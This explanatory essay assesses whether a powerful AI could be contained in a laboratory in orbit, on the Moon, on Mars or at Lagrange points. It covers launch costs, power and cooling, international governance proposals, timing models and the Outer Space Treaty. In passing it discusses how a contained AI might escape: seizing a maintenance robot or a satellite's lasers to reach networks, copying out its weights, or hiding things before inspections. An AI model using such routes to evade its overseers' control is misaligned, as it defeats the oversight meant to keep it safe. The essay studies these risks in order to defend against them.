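Replacements for one megawatt weigh 5.3 to 9.0 tonnes a year. For one gigawatt that comes to 5,300 to 9,000 tonnes a year, or 14.5 to 24.7 tonnes every day. The number of flights needed each year is

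N = M / (uV)

where M is the yearly mass, V is the most one rocket can carry, and u is the share of that capacity the operators manage to fill. If they fill 80%, a rocket with Falcon 9's capacity would have to fly 301 to 511 times a year, and one that lifts 100 tonnes would have to fly 66 to 113 times (calculated). These flights would only keep the system running. Putting it in orbit in the first place would mean launching 50,000 to 75,000 tonnes.

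A laboratory that kept testing the same model could skip upgrades to its chips, storage and network equipment, which account for about 1.6 tonnes per megawatt each year (calculated). The rest of the mass is mostly packaging and replacements for failed units and worn parts such as pumps and batteries, which the laboratory would still need.

Turyshev gives a technological readiness rating of 2 to 4, on a nine-step scale, to a one-megawatt cluster that robots alone can maintain. Engineers have operated robotic arms, laser links and docking systems in space for years. They haven't shown that robots there can make hundreds of replacements a year, including coolant connections, and recover from their own mistakes. A robot that could do this would also be a danger if the AI gained control of it.

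### A 100-megawatt site on the Moon

Nobody has published a costed design for an AI laboratory on the Moon, and there is no established price for landing thousands of tonnes there. The estimate below therefore adapts Turyshev's figures for orbit. It assumes that:

- The site delivers 100 megawatts to its computers and draws 125 megawatts in total.
- It weighs as much as a cluster of the same power in low orbit, 5,000 to 7,500 tonnes, and needs the same 530 to 900 tonnes of replacements a year.
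- Every kilogram of cargo landed on the Moon requires 6 to 10 kilograms in low Earth orbit, most of it propellant.

The last assumption comes from the rocket equation,

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv/v)

where m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after burning the fuel, Δv is the total change of speed, and v is the speed of the exhaust. Going from low orbit to the Moon's surface takes about 6 kilometres per second, and a methane engine's exhaust leaves at about 3.7, which gives a ratio of about 5. The lander's own tanks and engines account for part of what lands, so the ratio for cargo alone is higher.

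| Launch price to low orbit, per kg | Price per kg landed on the Moon | Delivering the site | Replacements per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,360 (Falcon 9 list price) | $20,000–34,000 | $101–252 billion | $11–30 billion |
| $1,500 (low end of current prices) | $9,000–15,000 | $45–113 billion | $5–14 billion |
| $200 (Google's condition for about 2035) | $1,200–2,000 | $6–15 billion | $0.6–1.8 billion |

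All the figures after the first column are calculated and cover only launches. Landers, equipment and chips would cost extra, and each $1,000 per kilogram spent on building the equipment would add $5 billion to $7.5 billion. A rocket that lifts 100 tonnes would need 300 to 750 flights to deliver the site, and another 32 to 90 a year to deliver replacements (calculated).

By Turyshev's figures, a 100-megawatt facility on Earth costs $1 billion to $4 billion without its chips. Transport to the Moon at the Falcon 9 price would cost at least 25 times as much. Even at $200 per kilogram, transport alone would cost more than the facility on Earth. According to *The Moon Should Be a Computer* (Shams, 2025), the first Colossus supercomputer in Memphis needs 150 megawatts and cost up to $4 billion. AI sites have since grown, and New Atlas describes data centers that need power on a gigawatt scale,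 about ten times what the lunar site would have.

Assuming that a lunar site weighs the same as an orbital one is generous, mainly because of the lunar night. On most of the Moon, night lasts more than 14 days, and running the site through it would take about 44 gigawatt-hours. Turyshev's figure for spacecraft batteries is 75 to 150 usable watt-hours per kilogram, so the site would need 295,000 to 590,000 tonnes of batteries (calculated), at least 39 times the mass of everything else. In April 2024 NASA ranked 187 areas of space technology that need work, with surviving the lunar night first and generating large amounts of power on the Moon and Mars second, according to the *NASA Innovative Advanced Concepts Phase I Final Report* (2025), a study of a lunar telescope.

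The builders could deal with this by switching the computers off at night, which would halve the site's work but also give its supervisors a regular pause. Or they could build on a ridge near one of the poles, where the Sun stays low but shines for most of the year. The power system in the telescope study is designed to survive 15 days of darkness, but to keep observations going only through shorter nights of two or three days. Batteries to supply 100 megawatts through even those shorter nights would weigh 40,000 to 120,000 tonnes (calculated), so the computers would probably have to stop then too.

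The third option is a nuclear reactor, which would supply power day and night. At the 25% efficiency that Turyshev uses as an example, a reactor for this site would produce 500 megawatts of heat and turn 125 megawatts of it into electricity. The site would have to radiate away the other 375 megawatts as well as the heat from the computers. Turyshev suggests radiating the reactor's waste heat at about 700 K, which would require several hundred square metres of extra radiator for each megawatt of computing. The reactor and its radiators would add to the mass estimated above.

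The surface ranges from about 35 K to 400 K. At its hottest, during the day, it is warmer than a 350 K radiator, so the radiators would have to face the sky and stay out of direct sunlight. The site would need about 250,000 square metres of radiators and, if solar panels worked as well there as in orbit, 564,000 square metres of panels (calculated).

The Moon does have one advantage over orbit, because builders could pile soil over the computers to protect them from radiation. Omar Shams imagines robots mining the Moon and making chips from its silicon until computers and solar panels covered half its surface. Shams mainly wants to supply energy for AI without overheating the Earth, but also mentions shelter from sabotage by rival states. Factories on the Moon would avoid most of the transport costs in the table, but they would give the AI the resources that the lunar containment plan would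 deny it. Turyshev considers making semiconductors in space extremely ambitious and a separate industry.

### Mars and the Lagrange points

Solar power is easier on Mars than on the Moon in one respect, because the night lasts only about 12 hours. Batteries to supply 100 megawatts overnight would weigh 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes, a small fraction of the lunar figure but still more than the rest of the equipment. Mars gets only 43% as much sunlight as Earth, so in clear conditions the panels would need to be 2.3 times as large as on Earth (calculated), and dust storms can darken the sky for weeks. Landing is also harder, and the heaviest loads landed there so far weighed about a tonne.

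Spare parts would be a bigger burden on Mars. Turyshev sizes the stock with

S = ΛL + 2.33√(ΛL)

where Λ is the number of failures per year and L is the time in years that a replacement takes to arrive. This gives about a 99% chance that the stock will last until the next delivery, if the failures are independent. A 100-megawatt site would lose about 2,400 computing units a year. With deliveries six months away, it would need 1,281 spares, weighing 32 tonnes. If the wait could last 33 months, as on Mars, it would need about 6,790, weighing 170 tonnes (calculated). Because efficient flights leave only about every 26 months, each departure would also have to carry 1,150 to 1,950 tonnes of routine replacements.

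Equipment sent to the Lagrange points, where Zhang would put AI computing, would not have to land. The nearer of Zhang's sites, the Earth–Moon L4 and L5 points, are as far from the Earth as the Moon is. Equipment at any of Zhang's sites tends to stay nearby even if its engines fail. The Earth's shadow never reaches the farther sites, at the Sun–Earth points, so a laboratory there would not need batteries for the night.

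Zhang wants the extra room and energy because AI may outgrow the Earth's power supplies, but gives no masses or costs. Reaching the Earth–Moon points from low orbit takes a change of speed of about 4 kilometres per second, compared with 6 for the Moon. With the same assumptions about vehicles, delivering 100 megawatts there at the Falcon 9 price would cost about $60 billion to $150 billion (calculated), roughly 60% of the cost for the Moon. Reaching the Sun–Earth points takes about as much fuel but much more time, about 10 months for the point ahead of the Earth and 14 months for the one behind it (calculated for a simple route).

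Two of Zhang's claims look too optimistic. Zhang expects systems to last more than 50 years, but Turyshev plans to replace computing hardware every three to five. Zhang also hopes to cool the computers enough to use superconducting circuits, which lose very little energy as heat. A radiator at 77 K needs about 430 times the area of one at 350 K to shed the same heat (calculated), so this would work only if the new circuits used hundreds of times less power.

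The best feature of these points for containment, which Zhang does not discuss, is that they have no soil or ice in useful quantities, so an AI there could build only with the equipment people had sent. A laboratory there would also be easier to power than one on the Moon or Mars. But anyone sent to repair or inspect a laboratory at the Sun–Earth points would take 10 to 14 months to arrive, and Turyshev expects equipment that far out to work almost entirely without help.

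### Training off Earth or only testing there

The 100-megawatt estimate is for a laboratory that trains its own models, but 100 megawatts may be too little for that. A training run that takes three months on a one-gigawatt site would take two and a half years on a 100-megawatt site with the same kind of chips, or five years if the computers stopped during the lunar night (calculated). By then, developers on Earth would have replaced both their chips and their models. Training does suit a distant site in one respect, because the builders could send the data on drives with the computers, and the results are small compared with the computation needed to produce them.

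Testing a finished model takes far less equipment. One rack of the kind SpaceX plans to launch has more than enough memory for a model with a terabyte of weights. The next table compares sites for a single 150-kilowatt computer, using Turyshev's figure of 50 to 75 kilograms per kilowatt and the Falcon 9 price.

| Site | What the figure covers | Cost (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed building on Earth | The facility | $1.5–6 million |
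| Low Earth orbit | Launch | $25–38 million |
| Moon | Launch, including fuel for the landing | $150–380 million |

The chips and the spacecraft or lander would cost extra at any location. A first mission would cost much more than this, because its designers couldn't spread the development costs over many copies. An AI company or a government could still afford it, but it's doubtful that either could afford the larger site at present prices.

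The small laboratory would also have to stop at night if it ran on solar power, because the batteries to keep its computer running would weigh 440 to 890 tonnes, compared with about 10 tonnes for everything else. Even one kilowatt of heating overnight would take 2.4 to 4.7 tonnes of batteries (calculated), so good insulation would be important.

Low orbit would be the quickest option. If SpaceX keeps to its schedule, a suitable satellite will exist by the end of 2027, and a customer could ask for one with a single restricted link instead of a connection to Starlink. The operators would have to impose any long delay themselves, as they would on Earth. An AI that got control of the satellite's other lasers could try to reach the network, but building the satellite without those lasers would remove that risk and save a little mass.

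Sending a model off Earth only once it is finished would not protect anyone during its development. Developers would still train it on Earth, where it might act through whatever tools and connections it had during training. The Hugging Face breach happened during development. A compromise would be to do the early training on Earth and send the model away before the stages in which it practises acting on its own. The saving, compared with doing all the training off Earth, would depend on how much of the computing those later stages use.

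The developers would also have to delete every copy of the model on Earth, including backups and saved versions from earlier in training. That would be hard for anyone outside the company to check, and the company would have good reason to keep a copy, since a failed landing could destroy the only other one. If it kept one, the AI on the Moon would be well isolated, but an identical AI on Earth would be contained only by the security of the company's own computers.

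## Would isolation help if other developers stayed on Earth?

A company that sent its AI to the Moon and deleted every other copy would still leave its competitors' systems on Earth. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one company isolates its AI and its own risk falls to zero, the total falls only to 37%. Isolation would help more if the other companies learned from it. If the isolated company's findings cut the risk at each of the other nine from 5% to 4%, the total would fall to 31%.

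The company that moved would also fall behind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, less than the seven months a flight to Mars takes. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks fewer than ten people could slow AI development if they all agreed to. But in Tom Reed's account of an interview, Irving says the heads of AI companies "only want to do the non-unilateral things."

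### The Island and MAGIC

Two proposals from 2023 deal with competitors by allowing the work at one secure site and banning it everywhere else. The investor Ian Hogarth described "The Island" in a Financial Times essay that April, which Today in the Markets' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* reprints. Experts trying to build "God-like AI," Hogarth's name for superintelligence, would work in an air-gapped facility with the best possible security. All other attempts would be illegal, and companies could sell the results "off-island" only once the results were provably safe.

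Hogarth calls this a thought experiment. He compares it to the strict controls on experiments that give viruses new abilities, and would regulate narrower AI more like new medicines. He cites CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of risky research. European governments have run the particle physics laboratory together since 1954. He doesn't say which countries would belong to the Island or how they would catch anyone who broke the ban.

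*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that any country could join by treaty, with the United States and China as possible founders. All members would enforce a ban on training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require cloud-computing companies to block them. Later, members would track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out or cheated. Only vetted experts would do the most advanced research. Staff at the consortium's air-gapped site would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives and prison sentences for leaking secrets.

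The researchers would first try to build a provably safe system with the abilities of existing models, and only then make it more capable. If they couldn't prove it safe, they would stop and wait. *Taking control* (2023) makes the same case for a single project, arguing that a worldwide limit on computing would free its staff from the pressure of a race.

MAGIC would first produce scientific results, such as new medical treatments, which members would share after a safety check. Later it might release general-purpose AI systems. Because these products are meant to leave isolation, an air gap would not protect anyone from a harmful design like the toothpaste in Lem's story. A reviewer would have to notice the problem. Even safety research could be risky to publish. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, someone outside could apply the method to the largest models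 and make them far more capable.

Hausenloy and colleagues raise several objections to their own plan. Connecting a system to the internet makes it more useful, so safer designs would lose in an open market, and they admit there is little evidence yet that such designs work. A single laboratory would probably make slower progress than many independent ones. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten, which would be harder to secure than one. They do not address whether governments would agree to the plan.

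Scher and colleagues reject joint development for a different reason. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence share human values, and an international body wouldn't either. A monopoly would remove the pressure to hurry, but its staff would still have to solve that problem.

No government has set up either project. Hogarth went on to chair a British government taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models but does not take over their development. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) has almost the opposite aim, proposing that mid-sized economies pool their computers and researchers to build models that compete with the leaders. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* is closer to MAGIC because it would put computing power under an international organisation.

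### Plans to postpone superintelligence

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, exempts no site from its limits on training. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban all training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Existing models could stay in use. The ban might last for decades, and one possible condition for lifting it is that a cautious, globally monitored project has been created, so something like MAGIC might come at the end of the ban.

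The treaty would also restrict research, because each year better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given ability to about a third. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. After ten more years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 18 minutes (calculated, at 10¹⁵ calculations per chip per second). If a site on the Moon took ten years to build, the ban protecting it would become much harder to enforce during that time.

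The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a shorter postponement, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would find an estimated 98.5% of all AI chips and move them to data centers that both could audit. They would then let AI improve up to an agreed limit, which they would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make more powerful systems safe.

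This plan relies on containment too, but on Earth. Guards would search people for storage drives, AIs from other companies and countries would watch the contained systems, and the data links would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. Transferring a terabyte of weights over 20 years works out to about 13 kilobits per second, which is slower than the radio link from Mars but a few times faster than the one New Horizons used from Pluto. Alexander says none of these measures would control a true superintelligence, which is why the plan doesn't involve building one at that stage.

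The AI Futures Project expects the agreement to break down eventually, so it doesn't recommend a longer halt. The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might also develop a dangerous AI after a decade or more. But *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the project as saying that a long halt would be better if the deal were stable and more capable AI did little to improve safety.

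Critics doubt that an international agreement is politically feasible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that private companies own America's data centers, courts can block the government from taking control of them, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the two countries would agree to watch each other's research without agreeing how to settle disputes about it, so they would resort to bargaining and threats. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says in Axios' *First look* that recommending the right policy is still good even if the audience probably won't listen. Scher and colleagues also say the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet.

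### Whether an enforced ban would need a site off Earth

A coalition that could find nearly every advanced chip, inspect data centers and punish cheats could also guard one building on Earth. Hausenloy and colleagues want a politically and geographically neutral location and suggest a country like Singapore. Putting the site on the Moon would do nothing about hidden projects on Earth. If a country had 6.7 gigawatts of AI computers, equivalent to about seven of today's largest data centers, and hid 1.5% of them, the hidden computers would use as much power as the entire 100-megawatt lunar laboratory (calculated).

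The AI Futures Project wants each side's data centers to be easy for the other side to seize. In its scenario, China builds new data centers in Canada and the United States builds them in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each owner would destroy its computers before the other side could take them, so neither could use them to race ahead. The Moon might seem more neutral, because no country owns it and no host government could seize a laboratory there. But because the laboratory would be hard for anyone to seize quickly, its owner would have less reason to destroy it.

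The coalition might consider an AI too dangerous to hold in any building on Earth. If its ban were effective, it could choose not to build the system, which would be cheaper than moving it off Earth and would not depend on a radio link staying secure. The best reason to build it anyway would be that the ban was about to fail and the coalition needed to learn how such systems behave before somebody else made one. In that case, there would probably be no time to build a laboratory on the Moon.

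### The cost of waiting

Any plan that makes the world wait for a safer AI also makes people wait for whatever good it could do. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and supposes that a superintelligence could cure ageing and disease. People alive now would then live for another 1,400 years on average, instead of 40. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching it at once gives people a longer expected life than never launching it as long as

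(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The more realistic question is how long to wait while safety improves. In Bostrom's simplest model of this, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is about nine years (calculated from Bostrom's formula). In the same model, waiting ten years for a site to be built shortens expected lives if the risk of launching now is below about 21%, even if the wait removes the risk completely. If the risk now is 50%, the wait has to bring it below 37% to lengthen expected lives (calculated).

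These results depend heavily on the 1,400 years and on counting only people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom criticises this focus on living people, which is unusual for Bostrom. His earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. If those people count, extinction is a far greater loss and a long wait is easier to justify. Bostrom chose to leave them out, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

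In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is often to develop a capable system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. Researchers would learn fastest during the pause because they could study the real system under controlled conditions. That is a good reason to have a secure laboratory, but it has to be ready when the system is. If builders started work on a lunar site only then, the pause could end before the site opened.

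Bostrom also lists ways a ban could backfire. Development might move to less cautious countries or into secret military projects, the authorities enforcing the ban might become totalitarian, and a single international body might postpone the release forever. These dangers come from the ban itself, so they apply to MAGIC wherever its laboratory is.

### Forecasts and construction time

Recent forecasts leave little time to build anything off Earth. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers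 debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for the automation of all work.

| Date | Forecast or plan for AI | Site off Earth |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Legg: 65% chance of minimal AGI by then | One computer rack in low orbit, if SpaceX keeps to its schedule |
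| 2029 | Christiano: high risk of a takeover by November | Arrival of a very small laboratory on Mars, if one is ready for the launch window around the start of the year (calculated) |
| 2030 | AI Futures Project: superintelligence if nobody intervenes | – |
| About 2035 | – | Launch prices may be low enough for large AI clusters in orbit |
| 2040 | Erdil: median date for full automation; AI Futures Project: target for superintelligence | – |

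The date for Mars is very optimistic, because even a one-rack laboratory would weigh about ten times as much as the heaviest object landed there so far. Flights to the Moon don't have to wait for launch windows like those for Mars, but NASA's quarantine laboratory took five years to plan, build and staff even though it was in Houston. If work on a lunar laboratory began in January 2027 and took as long, it would open in 2032.

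If Legg and Christiano are right, a laboratory on another world will come too late unless governments first postpone more capable AI by treaty. There may be time to build a small one if Erdil's median is right, but its builders would still need a reason to prefer it to a sealed building on Earth, which could open years earlier.

It is also too late to isolate models that have already been released, so a laboratory off Earth could isolate only unreleased ones. More than a billion people use AI, and anyone can download some of the most capable models. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Nobody can recall every copy of those weights. The AI Futures Project advises against releasing the weights of the most advanced models, because their safeguards are easy to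 remove and a secret project could use them to build something more powerful.

### Inspecting a laboratory under the Outer Space Treaty

A government or company that built such a laboratory would have to follow the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have joined. The treaty (United Nations, 2002) has no rules about AI, but several of its articles would apply.

Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continuously supervise them. It doesn't define continuous supervision, so lawyers could argue about whether a laboratory on Mars would comply during the weeks when the Sun blocks contact. If an international body such as MAGIC ran the site, the body and its member countries would share the responsibility. Under Article VII, the country that launches an object is liable for damage that the object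 or its parts cause to other countries or their citizens, including on Earth. The article was clearly written with falling wreckage in mind, and it may not cover harm done by a program the laboratory sent home by radio.

Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives the country that registers a spacecraft jurisdiction and control over it, even on the Moon. A lunar laboratory would therefore be under one country's authority, although nobody would own the ground beneath it. A company might register its laboratory in a country with weak AI laws, much as some shipowners register their ships in countries with looser rules.

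The Outer Space Treaty gives outsiders more access to a laboratory on the Moon than they would have to one on Earth. Article XII opens all stations and equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other member countries, provided that access is reciprocal and visitors give reasonable notice. But it doesn't explicitly let visitors read the computers' records or test the off switch, and they would have to arrange their own transport. The notice would also give the operators, or the AI, time to hide something. The article covers only celestial bodies, so it doesn't apply to a laboratory in orbit or at a Lagrange point.

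Other provisions would make containment harder. Article I guarantees free access to all areas of the Moon, and Article II forbids countries to claim territory there, so the owners could not legally close off a wide zone around the site. Under Article XI, countries should tell the public about the nature, location and results of their activities as far as is practicable, but MAGIC would keep much of its research secret. Article IV bans nuclear weapons in orbit and on celestial bodies, so the owners could not install a nuclear bomb, which is one of the ways to turn off an AI on Turchin's list. It also forbids military bases and weapons tests on the Moon, so a laboratory there could not openly develop AI weapons.

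A country that no longer wanted inspectors could leave the treaty by giving one year's notice. That might be enough time to send a team to the Moon, but inspectors could take up to 33 months to reach Mars for an unplanned inspection.
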